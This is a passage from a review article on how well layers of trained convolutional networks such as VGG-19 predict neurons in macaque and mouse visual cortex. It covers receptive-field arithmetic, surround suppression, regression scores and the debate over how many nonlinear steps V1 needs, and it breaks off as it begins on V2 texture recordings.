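# Convolutional network units as models of visual cortex in V1, V2 and beyond

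## Visual areas, receptive fields and convolutional networks

A convolutional neural network is a computer program that classifies images by passing them through a stack of small filters, whose values it learns from examples. Neuroscientists show the same pictures to a network and to a monkey, a mouse or a human volunteer, and measure how closely the numbers inside the network track activity in the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight. Lindsay (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*, reviewed the first years of this work and reported that the networks predicted the activity of neurons more accurately than any earlier method. Some of the resemblance is by design, because the networks' structure is based on a mid-twentieth-century account of how the first visual area of the cortex works.

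### The ventral pathway

Signals from the retina pass through the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), a relay in the thalamus, to the primary visual cortex (V1) at the back of the head. In primates, object recognition depends on the ventral pathway, which runs from V1 through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?* (DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust, 2012) reviews the evidence for this role. Damage near the start of the pathway causes blindness in part of the visual field, while damage to IT can impair just the ability to tell complex objects apart. Each area begins to respond roughly 10 milliseconds after the one before it, and about 100 milliseconds after light strikes the retina, much of IT already responds differently to different images. Signals have little time to travel back down the pathway in that interval, so many researchers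 model this first wave of activity as a one-way, feedforward process, although the cortex also has many connections running the other way.

Physiologists understand V1 better than any other visual area. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, recording from cats, found two main kinds of neuron there. A simple cell fires when a light or dark bar lies at a particular place and angle, and fires less as the bar turns away from that angle. A plot of firing rate against angle is called the cell's orientation tuning curve. A complex cell also prefers one angle, but responds just as strongly to a bar at several neighbouring places. Hubel and Wiesel concluded that a complex cell probably receives input from several simple cells that prefer the same angle at slightly different positions.

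Modellers usually write a simple cell as a Gabor filter, a patch of parallel stripes that fades out towards its edges. They multiply each pixel of the image by the filter's value there and add up the products. For a complex cell they combine several such filters. Hassanpour, Merlin and colleagues (2024) used four in *Primate V2 Receptive Fields Derived from Anatomically Identified Large-Scale V1 Inputs*, each with its stripes shifted a quarter of a cycle from the last. They set negative outputs to zero and summed the rest. As a bar moves across the patch, one filter's output falls while another's rises, so the sum changes little.

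### The classical receptive field and the surround

A neuron's classical receptive field is the region of the visual field where a stimulus on its own makes the neuron fire. To measure it, physiologists centre a grating (a patch of stripes) on the receptive field, using the orientation and stripe width that make the neuron fire most, and gradually enlarge it. The firing rate rises to a peak and then, in many neurons, drops as the patch grows further. This drop is called surround suppression, and the region that causes it is the surround. A stimulus in the surround evokes no response on its own, but it changes the response to a stimulus in the centre.

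In primate V1, the surround extends 12.5 degrees of visual angle or more from the centre of the receptive field, and its influence weakens with distance, according to *Circuits and Mechanisms for Surround Modulation in Visual Cortex* (Angelucci, Bijanzadeh and colleagues, 2017). Suppression is strongest when centre and surround share the same orientation, stripe width, direction and speed of motion. Even when the centre stimulus has an orientation the neuron does not prefer, the most suppressive surround is the one that matches that orientation, provided the neuron still responds to the centre. A surround that suppresses the response to a high-contrast centre can strengthen the response to a low-contrast one. The size-tuning curve also peaks at a larger diameter when contrast is low, so a V1 neuron has no single receptive field size that holds for every stimulus.

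Physiologists still disagree about the wiring behind surround effects. Angelucci and colleagues propose that feedforward input from the LGN, horizontal connections within V1 and feedback from higher areas all contribute. The feedforward part is fast, short in range and mostly untuned for orientation, whereas the orientation-tuned part lags the neuron's first response by 10 to 30 milliseconds. A surround stimulus also reduces both the excitatory and the inhibitory current that a V1 cell receives, which extra inhibition alone would not do. In *Stabilized Supralinear Network Model of Responses to Surround Stimuli*, Obeid and Miller (2025) set out to reproduce this result, among other findings, with a circuit model.

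At a more abstract level, the standard description of surround suppression is divisive normalization. In its simplest form:

response = drive from the centre ÷ (constant + weighted activity of a pool of other neurons)

If the pool includes neurons whose receptive fields lie in the surround, a larger grating raises the denominator but not the numerator, so the response falls. In *Integrating Flexible Normalization into Mid-Level Representations of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Sanchez Giraldo and Schwartz describe a more flexible version, in which the surround contributes to the division only to the degree that its activity statistically depends on activity in the centre. Activity tends to be dependent at two points within a uniform patch of grass, but not at two points on either side of an object's edge. This version predicts V1 responses to natural images better than uniform normalization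 does.

### What was known about V2

The step from V1 to V2 is much less clear. V2 gets the vast majority of its feedforward input from V1 and stops responding when experimenters silence V1. Its receptive fields are about twice as wide as V1's, but Ziemba, Freeman and colleagues point out in *Contextual modulation of sensitivity to naturalistic image structure in macaque V2* (2018) that its neurons have much the same selectivity for bars and gratings as V1 neurons. Physiologists have found V2 neurons that prefer long edges, angles, curves, texture borders or depth cues, but no small set of stimulus dimensions organises V2 the way orientation and stripe width organise V1.

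Researchers use naturalistic textures to distinguish V2 neurons from V1 neurons. They synthesise a texture by adjusting random noise until its statistics match those of a photograph, such as one of bark or gravel. They then scramble the texture into spectrally matched noise, which has the same contrast at every orientation and spatial frequency but lacks the higher-order structure. A neuron's modulation index is its response to the texture minus its response to the noise, divided by the sum of the two. A neuron that fires 30 spikes per second to the texture and 20 to the noise has an index of 0.2. The average index is above zero in V2 but not in V1. *Neuronal and Behavioral Responses to Naturalistic Texture Images in Macaque Monkeys* confirmed this difference in animals performing a task.

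The origin of V2's preference for texture is disputed. Hassanpour and colleagues injected a tracer into V2 to find the V1 cells that project to a given spot. On average, 48 per cent of those cells preferred an orientation within 22.5 degrees of the spot's own, compared with the 25 per cent expected from an even spread. A weighted sum of these inputs reproduced both V2's orientation tuning and its greater sensitivity to texture, which favours a feedforward origin. However, *Mesoscale functional organization and connectivity of color, disparity, and naturalistic texture* reports brain imaging of human V2 that showed no clear columns for texture, which would fit a preference acquired mainly through feedback from areas such as V4. This matters for network models because a feedforward network has the right kind of mechanism for V2 only if a sum of V1 inputs is enough. If the preference comes mainly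 from feedback, the network can at best produce similar responses by a different mechanism.

### From Hubel and Wiesel to trained networks

In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima turned Hubel and Wiesel's scheme into a working model, the Neocognitron. Its S-cells applied one small grid of weights at every location of the image, its C-cells pooled S-cells with the same weights at neighbouring locations, and further pairs of S and C stages followed. HMAX, a prominent model of the 1990s, kept the scheme and made each C-cell output the maximum of its inputs. In 1989 computer scientists had trained a small network of the same general shape to read handwritten digits, using backpropagation, which adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces the error at the output. The approach became popular in 2012, when the eight-layer network AlexNet far outperformed its rivals on ImageNet, a collection of more than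 a million photographs in a thousand categories. Two years later neuroscientists were using networks trained on object recognition to predict recordings from V4 and IT. The predictions drew attention because nobody had fitted the networks' filters to the brain.

### What a convolutional layer does

A convolutional layer first filters the image. A filter is a small grid of weights, often 3 by 3. At every position in the image, the layer multiplies the weights by the pixel values and adds up the products. For example, a filter might have −1 in its left column, 0 in its middle column and +1 in its right column. On a uniform patch the products cancel and the output is 0. If the left column of the patch is dark (0) and the right column is bright (1), the output is 3. If the two columns are swapped, the output is −3. The filter detects vertical edges of one polarity, much as a simple cell does.

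The outputs of one filter at all positions form a feature map. A unit is a single element of a layer, at one position in one feature map. All units in a map share the same weights, so they have the same preference and differ only in which part of the image they respond to. A layer has as many maps as filters. The first layer of VGG16, a widely used network with thirteen convolutional layers, has 64 filters and takes images 224 pixels square. This gives 64 maps of 224 by 224 units, or more than three million units, which share 1,792 adjustable numbers. Deeper filters work on feature maps instead of pixels, and each one spans all the maps of the layer below, so a unit in the second layer can combine many different first-layer preferences. Neurons in the cortex don't share exact copies of the same weights, though neurons with similar preferences are found at many places in the visual field.

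Rectification then sets negative outputs to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The edge of the wrong polarity now gives 0 instead of −3. Without this step, stacking layers would be pointless, because a sequence of weighted sums is equivalent to a single weighted sum.

Pooling follows some of the convolutional layers. Max pooling takes the largest value in a small window, typically 2 by 2 units, then moves the window by two units, which halves the width and height of the map. In the example, a single unit gives its full output of 3 for two neighbouring positions of the edge, and a unit after pooling, the network's version of a complex cell, does so for three. Repeated pooling further increases this tolerance to the edge's position.

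Some networks also normalize their units' outputs. The original AlexNet used local response normalization, which borrows from neuroscience and divides each unit's output by the activity of other filters at the same position. This division uses only one position, so it includes nothing from the surround. Batch normalization, now more common, is meant to speed up training and rescales each map with statistics gathered during training. These statistics are fixed after training, so they don't change with the context in a particular image. Neither operation is the divisive normalization that physiologists use to explain surround suppression.

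### How large a part of the image can affect a unit

Every unit has a theoretical receptive field, which consists of all the input pixels that can affect it. The architecture alone fixes its size. To calculate it, one needs the width of each filter or pooling window (the kernel), the number of steps by which it moves (the stride), and the jump, meaning the distance in input pixels between two neighbouring units. The image itself has a size of 1 and a jump of 1. Each further stage then updates both numbers:

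new size = old size + (kernel − 1) × old jump

new jump = old jump × stride

The first rule holds because a kernel 3 units wide takes in two more units than a kernel 1 unit wide, and each extra unit lies one jump further out on the image. In VGG16, every convolution has a kernel of 3 and a stride of 1, and every pooling layer has a kernel of 2 and a stride of 2.

| Stage of VGG16 | Kernel | Stride | Theoretical receptive field (pixels across) | Jump afterwards (pixels) |
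|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Convolution 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| First pooling | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Convolution 3 | 3 | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| Convolution 4 | 3 | 1 | 14 | 2 |
| Second pooling | 2 | 2 | 16 | 4 |
| Convolution 5 | 3 | 1 | 24 | 4 |
| Convolution 6 | 3 | 1 | 32 | 4 |
| Convolution 7 | 3 | 1 | 40 | 4 |
| Third pooling | 2 | 2 | 44 | 8 |

Each pooling layer adds few pixels to the receptive field itself, but it doubles the number that every later convolution adds. A convolution before the first pooling widens the field by 2 pixels, and one between the second and third widens it by 8. Applying the rule through the fifth and last pooling gives a field of 212 pixels and a jump of 32, matching the values that Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019) list for this network in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*.

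These numbers are theoretical receptive field sizes, which are not equivalent to the classical receptive field sizes measured in physiology. A pixel outside a unit's theoretical receptive field has no effect on the unit, whereas stimuli well outside a neuron's classical receptive field can change its response. In a feedforward network, anything that acts as the surround must therefore lie inside the theoretical receptive field.

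Pixels inside the field also differ greatly in influence. After two 3-wide convolutions, the five pixels in a row reach the unit by 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 routes. In two dimensions, the central pixel has nine routes and a corner pixel has one. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) showed that with many layers this influence approaches a bell curve. The theoretical field grows in proportion to the number of layers, but the width of the bell grows only with the square root of that number, so the effective part becomes a smaller fraction of the field as layers are added. The mathematics assumes simplified networks with random or uniform weights, and training can enlarge the effective field. Still, the nominal 212 pixels overstate the size of the area that drives a typical unit.

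Physiologists measure receptive fields in degrees of visual angle, but a network's input is in pixels, so an experimenter comparing the two must choose a conversion. At 80 pixels per degree, a unit with a 24-pixel receptive field covers 0.3 degrees, and at 40 pixels per degree it covers 0.6.

To find something closer to a classical receptive field, researchers have to test the unit as if it were a neuron. Pan, DeForge and Schwartz (2023), in *Generalizing biological surround suppression based on center surround similarity*, showed each unit gratings of 12 orientations, 24 stripe widths, three sizes and eight phases, picked the combination with the strongest response, and then varied the grating's diameter. They took the smallest diameter that gave at least 95 per cent of the maximum response as the edge of the centre, and treated the rest of the theoretical receptive field as the surround.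 The border is less clean than in the cortex, because some units responded to the surround alone, which by the physiological definition should produce no response. In the early layers of VGG16, the theoretical receptive fields were so small that hardly any unit had room for both a centre and a surround.

### Comparing units with neurons

The most direct way to compare network units with neurons is to test single units with physiologists' stimuli, as Pan and colleagues did. Researchers plot the same tuning curves for units as for neurons (response against orientation, size or contrast) and check whether the shapes agree. Testing one unit per feature map is usually enough, because all units in a map share their weights. The method shows which properties match, but only among those that researchers chose to test.

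Researchers use regression more to predict a neuron's responses than to gain insight into them. They record the neuron's responses to hundreds or thousands of images, feed the same images to the network, and look for the weighted sum of one layer's units that best reproduces the responses. The accuracy of this weighted sum on images left out of the fitting is the layer's linear predictivity. In layer-to-area matching, researchers repeat this for each layer and assign to a brain area the layer that best predicts its responses. The 2014 study of V4 and IT found that the last layer best predicted IT and the layer before it best predicted V4. Later studies found that early-to-middle layers predict V1 well.

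Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares how a brain and a network distinguish between images, without fitting to individual neurons. For every pair of images, the researcher calculates how differently a whole population responds to the two, first in the brain and then in a network layer. The score is the correlation between the two lists of differences. RSA can compare systems that have no units in common, such as a brain scan and a network. Lindsay notes that regression can give extra weight to the units that matter for a given neuron, while RSA does not reweight the population. With both methods, the researcher's choices can affect the result.

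Any such score has to be compared with a ceiling, because a neuron does not fire the same number of spikes each time the same image appears, and no model that takes only the image as input can predict that variation. The explainable variance is the part of a neuron's response variance that is due to the stimulus, and the noise ceiling is the best score a perfect model could reach given the remaining variance. Suppose a neuron averages 5 spikes per image, and its mean count varies from image to image with a variance of 5. If its firing is roughly Poisson, as DiCarlo and colleagues describe, the trial-to-trial variance is about equal to the mean, which adds another 5. Half of the variance in single trials is then explainable, so a model that captures 40 per cent of the total has captured 80 per cent of the explainable variance. Averaging ten repeats of each image reduces the noise variance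 to 0.5 and raises the ceiling to 91 per cent. Scores from two laboratories are therefore hard to compare unless both report their ceilings.

The significance of a good score depends on whether the resemblance holds past V1, where there is no settled account of what the neurons compute, and past the classical receptive field, where the brain relies partly on horizontal and feedback connections that a standard feedforward network lacks. It also depends on whether the resemblance helps explain the network. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) observed that researchers can read every weight and activation in a network, but that this access alone had not shown them how the network works. Methods from physiology might help, and so might a demonstrated likeness to a brain area that physiologists already understand. But the review also reports that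 when experimenters deleted units one at a time from networks that classify images, a unit's selectivity for a class of object was a poor guide to how much the network's accuracy fell.

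## Predicting V1 neurons from the layers of a trained network

Trained networks have stronger alternatives in V1 than in any other visual area, because physiologists' models of simple and complex cells already predict part of V1 neurons' responses. *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images* (Cadena, Denfield and colleagues, 2019) compared both kinds of model on the same recordings. The network was VGG-19, which has sixteen convolutional layers to VGG16's thirteen and was trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Its fifth convolutional layer predicted V1 responses best, and did somewhat better than the best hand-built model. That layer is much deeper than the textbook account of V1 would suggest, and researchers have since disagreed about how to interpret the result.

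### The recordings and the weighted sum

Cadena and colleagues recorded from V1 neurons in two awake macaques that fixated on a small target while a new image appeared every 60 milliseconds, with no gap. The set contained 1,450 grey-scale photographs and four synthetic textures made from each, 7,250 images in all. The textures ranged from patterns close to noise, which shared only very local statistics with the photograph, to patterns that matched its statistics almost perfectly over one or two degrees. Every image was two degrees across, faded towards its edge, and was centred on the receptive fields of the neurons near the electrode. The researchers counted each neuron's spikes from 40 to 100 milliseconds after an image appeared. Such short presentations evoke mostly feedforward responses, and images this small stimulate little of the surround, so the conditions favoured a feedforward network.

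They kept the 166 neurons in which the stimulus accounted for at least 15 per cent of the response variance, with an average of 28.5 per cent. A model that captures half of the explainable variance therefore captures only about a seventh of the variance in single trials.

For each neuron and each layer they fitted a weighted sum of the layer's units, then passed the result through an exponential to keep the predicted firing rate positive:

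predicted rate = exp(weight 1 × unit 1 + weight 2 × unit 2 + … + constant)

The difficulty is the number of weights. The network received the central 1.1 degrees of each image at 40 by 40 pixels. By the fifth layer, two rounds of pooling have reduced this to maps of 10 by 10 units, but the layer has 256 of them, so each neuron needs 25,600 weights. At most 5,800 images were available for fitting. With more weights than images, countless settings of the weights reproduce the training responses exactly, including the noise, and most of them predict the responses to new images poorly.

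Cadena and colleagues dealt with this through regularization, adding three penalties to the fitting error. The first grows with the absolute size of every weight, so a weight stays away from zero only if it improves the prediction by more than it adds to the penalty. The second discourages abrupt changes in weight between neighbouring positions in a map, and the third favours readouts that use few maps. The fifth layer explained 0.52 of the explainable variance with all three penalties and 0.33 with none. Dropping any single penalty lowered the score only slightly, to between 0.49 and 0.51. A more rigid readout, in which each neuron had to use one spatial mask for all the maps, reached 0.45.

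Changing the penalties alone moved the fifth layer's score by 19 percentage points, almost as much as the gap between the fifth layer (51.6 per cent) and the first (31 per cent). The score therefore depends on both the layer and the readout. The first layer also requires more weights. By the same arithmetic, its 64 maps of 40 by 40 units need 102,400 weights per neuron, four times as many as the fifth layer. The penalties keep the surplus weights small, but they may not do so equally well for both layers, so part of the first layer's poor score could come from the harder fit.

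### The fifth layer and its rivals

Prediction improved steadily from the first layer to the fifth (conv3_1), then declined steadily. Cadena and colleagues tested several other models on the same 166 neurons.

| Model | Explainable variance captured (%) |
|---|---|
| One filter per neuron, then an exponential | 16.3 |
| VGG-19, first layer | 31 |
| One-layer convolutional network trained on the neurons | 34.5 |
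| Bank of Gabor filters with simple- and complex-cell outputs | 45.6 |
| Three-layer convolutional network trained on the neurons | 49.8 |
| VGG-19, fifth layer | 51.6 |

Cadena and colleagues trained all the filters of the three-layer network on the recordings, without object categories, and shared one set of filters across all neurons. It came within two points of VGG-19 but needed more data. When the researchers fitted the models to only one of the five image types, a fifth of the data, VGG-19's predictions were as good as before, while the three-layer network's became clearly worse. VGG-19's filters were already fixed, so the recordings only had to set the readout. Training on object recognition had, in effect, greatly reduced the recording time needed. The type of image used for fitting hardly mattered, and even the noise-like textures worked as well as photographs for learning to predict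 responses to photographs.

The most important rival model is a bank of Gabor filters with three sizes, three stripe widths per size and eight orientations. For each pair of filters a quarter-cycle apart, it also includes the sum of their squared responses, which is the standard model of a complex cell. The bank has no learned filters, yet it reached 88 per cent of VGG-19's score. The advantage of deep networks over the classical account of V1 was statistically significant but amounted to six percentage points.

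To find out where those six points came from, Cadena and colleagues ran Gabor patches through their fitted models and sorted the neurons by the resulting tuning curves. The gain over the Gabor bank was no larger for complex cells than for simple ones, or for sharply tuned neurons than for broadly tuned ones. They concluded that the computation missing from the Gabor bank is probably one that most V1 cells share, and they named divisive normalization as a candidate. They could not test it directly because nobody had yet turned it into a model that predicts responses to natural images.

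*Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex* describes such a test on the same 166 neurons. A model that learned to divide each filter's output by the activity of others beat a model that only pooled the outputs of small filters, and closed about half the gap between that model and the best convolutional network. Part of the extra layers' contribution is therefore divisive normalization, which physiologists had already described using gratings.

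### Pixels, degrees and the claim that layer five is V1

Cadena and colleagues had to choose how many image pixels correspond to one degree of the monkey's visual field. They assumed that the 224-pixel-wide images VGG-19 was trained on would span 6.4 degrees, or 35 pixels per degree. At this scale, the 24-pixel theoretical receptive field of a fifth-layer unit spans roughly 0.68 degrees. That is about the size they expected for their neurons' receptive fields, which lay 1 to 3 degrees from the centre of gaze. A first-layer unit covers three pixels, less than a tenth of a degree.

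The fifth layer might therefore have predicted the neurons best only because its units' receptive fields happened to be the right size. To check, the researchers rescaled the images by factors of 0.67 and 1.5 and repeated the comparison for the third to seventh layers. The table gives the theoretical receptive field of each layer, in degrees, at the three scales.

| Layer | Receptive field (pixels) | Images × 0.67 | Original scale | Images × 1.5 |
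|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third (conv2_1) | 10 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Fourth (conv2_2) | 14 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Fifth (conv3_1) | 24 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Sixth (conv3_2) | 32 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Seventh (conv3_3) | 40 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

When the images were rescaled, the best layer shifted each time towards the one whose units matched the neurons in size. The fifth layer at the original scale still had the highest score overall, which Cadena and colleagues take as evidence that it offers the best features for V1. But the fourth layer, whose units cover 0.6 degrees on the smaller images, scored only slightly lower. The result supports a narrower claim, that in VGG-19 the fifth layer predicts these neurons best at about 35 pixels per degree, and the fourth does nearly as well at a coarser scale.

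Rescaling the images cannot show whether the first two layers would also predict V1 neurons well if their receptive fields were the right size. A second-layer unit has a receptive field five pixels wide. For it to cover 0.68 degrees, the images would have to shrink to about 7 pixels per degree, which is too coarse to show stripes finer than about 3.7 cycles per degree. The unit's input would then lack the detail that many neurons respond to. Only a network with wider filters in its early layers can separate the effect of receptive field size from that of depth.

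The layer that corresponds to V1 varies with the architecture. Some networks have large filters from the start, such as AlexNet, whose first filters are 11 pixels wide. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* based a model of 453 macaque V1 neurons on the first layer of ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network. For 443 of the neurons, the model's predictions correlated above 0.4 with average responses to new images. The correspondence with V2 also varies. *Deep neural networks capture texture sensitivity in V2* found a more gradual match in VGG16 than in AlexNet, which it attributes to VGG16's smaller receptive fields.

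The order in which layers match visual areas has held up better than the exact layer matched to each area. *An Expanded Triple-N Dataset Reveals Hierarchical Dynamics and Cross-Species Correspondence* (2026) presents new macaque recordings from V1 to IT, and early layers again matched early areas while late layers matched IT. However, early convolutional layers were the best match for both V1 and V2, so the method did not distinguish the two areas at this resolution.

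### How many nonlinear steps V1 needs

The output of a fifth-layer unit in VGG-19 has passed through seven nonlinear steps, five rectifications and two rounds of max pooling. The classical model of a simple cell has one nonlinear step, and that of a complex cell has one or two. Cadena and colleagues concluded that the best models of V1 need at least four. The network they trained on the neurons' responses has four, one after each of its three layers and one after the readout, and versions with one or two layers did worse. Cadena and colleagues argue that neuroscientists should stop thinking of V1 as a bank of Gabor filters.

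An alternative explanation is that units in deeper layers of VGG-19 also have larger receptive fields. On the standard account, a complex cell sums the rectified outputs of several filters, each as wide as the cell's receptive field. The first layer of VGG-19 also produces rectified outputs, but its filters are less than a tenth of a degree wide. If the layer has filters of both polarities, a weighted sum of their outputs can recombine the positive and negative halves and so rebuild a simple cell. It cannot rebuild a complex cell, because the small filters would have to be combined into a wide striped filter before rectification, and their outputs are already rectified. VGG-19 only gets filters as wide as a V1 receptive field after several convolutions, each followed by a rectification. The fifth layer could therefore predict V1 well whether or not V1 itself uses the intermediate steps.

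The Gabor bank gives some idea of how much filter size alone can do. Its largest filters span 0.6 degrees, and it has one squaring step before the readout, yet it beat VGG-19's first layer by almost 15 points. That is about three quarters of the 20-point gain from the first layer to the fifth, so the case for several nonlinear steps depends on the remaining quarter.

Zhang, Lee and colleagues, in *Convolutional neural network models of V1 responses to complex patterns*, tested which components of a convolutional network mattered. They used calcium imaging, which tracks firing through a fluorescent signal, to record from 1,142 neurons in the upper layers of V1 in one macaque and 979 in another. The stimuli were up to 9,500 black-and-white patterns made up of bars, gratings, curves, corners, crosses and combinations of these. Some neurons responded more than twice as strongly to their best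 curve, corner, cross or combination as to any bar or grating.

Their main network had a single convolutional layer of nine filters, followed by rectification, max pooling and a weighted sum, and they fitted it to each neuron separately. It outperformed Gabor models of simple and complex cells, most clearly for neurons that preferred complicated shapes. When they removed or swapped components one by one, thresholding (the rectification step) made the largest difference and max pooling a smaller one. Applying the same filter at many positions also helped. A single layer therefore already did well with filters of about the right size, which were 9 pixels wide, or 0.6 degrees at the scale they used of 15 pixels per degree.

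Zhang and colleagues also fitted a pretrained VGG network to their neurons, and its higher layers predicted responses better than its lower ones, much as in the other laboratory. This seems to support a deep V1, but *Complexity and diversity in sparse code priors improve receptive field characterization*, a later analysis of the same pattern data, reports that in the original tests, adding layers to the network fitted directly to the neurons did not improve its predictions. The two results are compatible if depth in VGG matters mainly because it provides larger and more varied filters, which a network trained on the neurons can learn in its first layer. Responses to simple black-and-white patterns may also be easier to model than responses to photographs. Cadena and colleagues found that one layer was not enough for photographs and textures.

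Kindel, Christensen and Zylberberg (2019), in *Using deep learning to probe the neural code for images*, used a third data set, the responses of neurons in anaesthetised monkeys to 270 natural images, each shown 20 times. The fifth layer of VGG was again the best of that network's layers, but a network with two convolutional layers, trained on the neurons themselves, did better. Its predictions had a noise-corrected correlation of 0.556 with the responses of 355 neurons. Squared, that is roughly 31 per cent of the explainable variance, well below the other laboratory's 51.6 per cent. Part of the difference comes from the selection of neurons. Kindel and colleagues included all 355, and for those firing above 5 spikes per second the correlation was 0.69, or roughly 48 per cent of the explainable variance. They also had far fewer images to train on.

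Earlier work with convolutional networks had suggested that V1 relies on far more nonlinear computation than a Gabor filter with a simple nonlinearity. Miao and Tong (2023), in *Convolutional neural network models of neuronal responses in macaque V1*, argued against this deep account, concluding from their own network models of macaque V1 that its nonlinear processing is limited. Their paper first appeared as a preprint and later in the *Journal of Vision*.

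### Smaller models of the same cells

The most direct evidence since then comes from *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* (2025), in which Du, Núñez-Ochoa and colleagues fitted new models to the recordings of the 166 neurons. They started with a network of four convolutional layers and removed parts as long as the predictions stayed equally good. A network with two layers predicted the responses as well as one with four, and both explained 0.56 of the explainable variance. The previous best score was 0.50 by their estimate and 0.516 by that of Cadena and colleagues.

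Du and colleagues found the same in mice with a much larger dataset of about 14,500 reliable neurons, each recorded during more than 30,000 images. Models with one, two, three and four layers explained 0.61, 0.71, 0.73 and 0.73 of the explainable variance. An older network design explained 0.37 with one layer and needed three or four to level off. They traced most of the difference to the readout. The older design predicted each neuron from a single position in the feature maps, whereas theirs summed over a patch. Here too, part of the apparent need for depth disappeared once the model could cover enough of the image in other ways.

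They then narrowed the layers. Sixteen filters were enough in the first layer, and most of these resembled either Gabor filters or the centre-surround filters typical of the retina and LGN. The second layer had to stay wide, with 320 maps, when one network modelled all the neurons. So they built a separate "minimodel" for each neuron, with the sixteen first-layer filters held fixed and a penalty that switched off unneeded second-layer maps. The minimodels predicted as well as the full network, and used about 7 second-layer maps for an average monkey neuron and 32 for an average mouse neuron.

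Du and colleagues infer from this that all V1 neurons share a small set of filters, which V1 combines in a great variety of ways. This is more computation than in the classical account, where a complex cell needs only a few similar filters at shifted positions, but much less than in a network with five convolutional layers. They suggest that the first layer of their model may correspond to the LGN, in which case V1 itself would add little more than one layer. Physiologists could test this prediction, but the fits alone can't confirm it.

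The small models are also easier to inspect. Du and colleagues measured how well the output at each stage of each model separated categories of texture while ignoring differences between examples of the same category. This ability changed little through the two convolutional layers and rose sharply at the final sum over positions and maps, where many neuroscientists would have expected a gradual increase throughout. Nguyen, Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues (2024) had a similar aim in *Estimating receptive fields of simple and complex cells in early visual cortex*. They used a compact network with adjustable rectification, so that one model covers simple cells, complex cells and the range between them.

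A weakness of the monkey result is its small data set. With only 7,250 images, the deeper networks overfitted, and Du and colleagues had to penalise the networks' weights more heavily. In mice, where images were plentiful, a third layer still added two points, so a larger monkey data set might show a modest benefit from further layers. The refit does show that the published recordings do not require them.

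*Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2* reports that two hand-built models still explained V1 responses better than every learned model in the comparison. One is made of Gabor filters with parameters taken from physiology, and the other is a fixed pyramid of oriented filters. The researchers suspect that receptive field size is again the cause, because their learned models of V1 had only a single layer with 11-pixel filters.

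*Hand-Engineered Image-Computable Models Can Still Outperform DNNs in V1 Similarity* (Mendki, Srivastava and Soni, 2026) compared many networks with scans of human V1 from eight people who had viewed the same 515 photographs. HMAX, a 1990s model with fixed filters and max pooling, scored highest under RSA. When each measured point in V1 had to be paired with a single model unit, HMAX was statistically tied with the best model. The most modern networks were no better than HMAX as models of V1, although they were better models of IT. Each point in a brain scan pools the activity of very many neurons, which may blur the differences that gave deep networks their lead in predicting single cells. Still, given these results, we can't assume that a network that recognises objects better is also a better model of V1.

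### Tuning of single units

All the scores so far come from weighted sums that can combine hundreds of units to predict one neuron, so a good score doesn't imply that any single unit behaves like a V1 cell. In 2021 a group of neuroscientists skipped the fitting and tested individual units the way physiologists test neurons. They took several early and middle layers from each of 13 networks, including AlexNet, VGG and ResNet, and assumed four different fields of view from 4 to 10 degrees, which gave 736 candidate models of V1. For each candidate they sampled units at random, showed them gratings, textures and noise, and measured 22 properties that physiologists had measured in macaque V1, such as the sharpness of orientation tuning, the preferred stripe width and the size of grating that evokes the largest response.

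They then compared distributions. If a third of macaque V1 cells are broadly tuned, for instance, about a third of the units should be too. They scaled the score for each property so that 1 means the network's distribution is as close to the monkeys' as a second physiology experiment's would be. Individual units resembled V1 neurons closely on this test. For each of the 22 properties, at least one candidate scored above 0.9, including the surround properties, for which feedforward networks have no dedicated circuit.

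No candidate matched all the properties, though. The scores for some pairs of properties were negatively correlated. For example, layers whose units had the right size tended to have the wrong sensitivity to texture (a correlation of −0.59 across the candidates). When the researchers averaged the properties into one score, the best layer of any network reached 0.81. A classical model with Gabor filters, simple and complex cells and divisive normalization, its parameters taken from published physiology, reached 0.90. The simpler Gabor bank that VGG-19 had beaten in 2019 reached only 0.70. How a network compares with "the classical model" therefore depends heavily on which version of that model is used.

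The image-scale problem affected this comparison too. A candidate's theoretical receptive field in degrees explained more of the variation in overall score than its depth did, though depth mattered most for texture sensitivity and surround effects. The scores correlated moderately with those from regression (0.61 across the 736 candidates), so layers that predict neurons well tend to contain units with V1-like tuning. Networks with a more V1-like layer also made object recognition errors that were more like people's (a correlation of 0.79 over 52 cases). But the 52 cases are 13 networks at four scales each, so there are far fewer than 52 independent observations.

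Models that predict V1 responses more accurately still show a mismatch in tuning. Prokop (2026), in *State-of-the-art DNN models of primary visual cortex only partially predict results*, ran a broad set of classical V1 experiments on a leading model trained to predict macaque V1 responses to natural images. The model reproduced the direction of several known effects, including surround suppression and a stronger response to black than to white. But the effects, and the variation between cells, were often several times smaller than in the animals. Natural photographs rarely contain the isolated gratings and sharp contrasts that physiologists use to bring out these effects, so a model can make small errors on the effects throughout training without lowering its score much.

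## Texture experiments that compare network layers with V2

Researchers can compare how well a network layer and a bank of Gabor filters predict V1 neurons, but V2 has no such standard model. Most comparisons between networks and V2 instead rely on the finding that V2 neurons respond more strongly to naturalistic textures than to spectrally matched noise. Many also use the same recordings, from 102 V1 neurons and 103 V2 neurons in 13 anaesthetised macaques.

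### The recordings from V2

The physiologists made their stimuli from 15 photographs of textures. They synthesised 15 textures, which they call a family, and 15 noise images from each photograph. Each image appeared 20 times, for 100 milliseconds each time, in a patch four degrees wide, roughly twice the width of a typical V2 receptive field.

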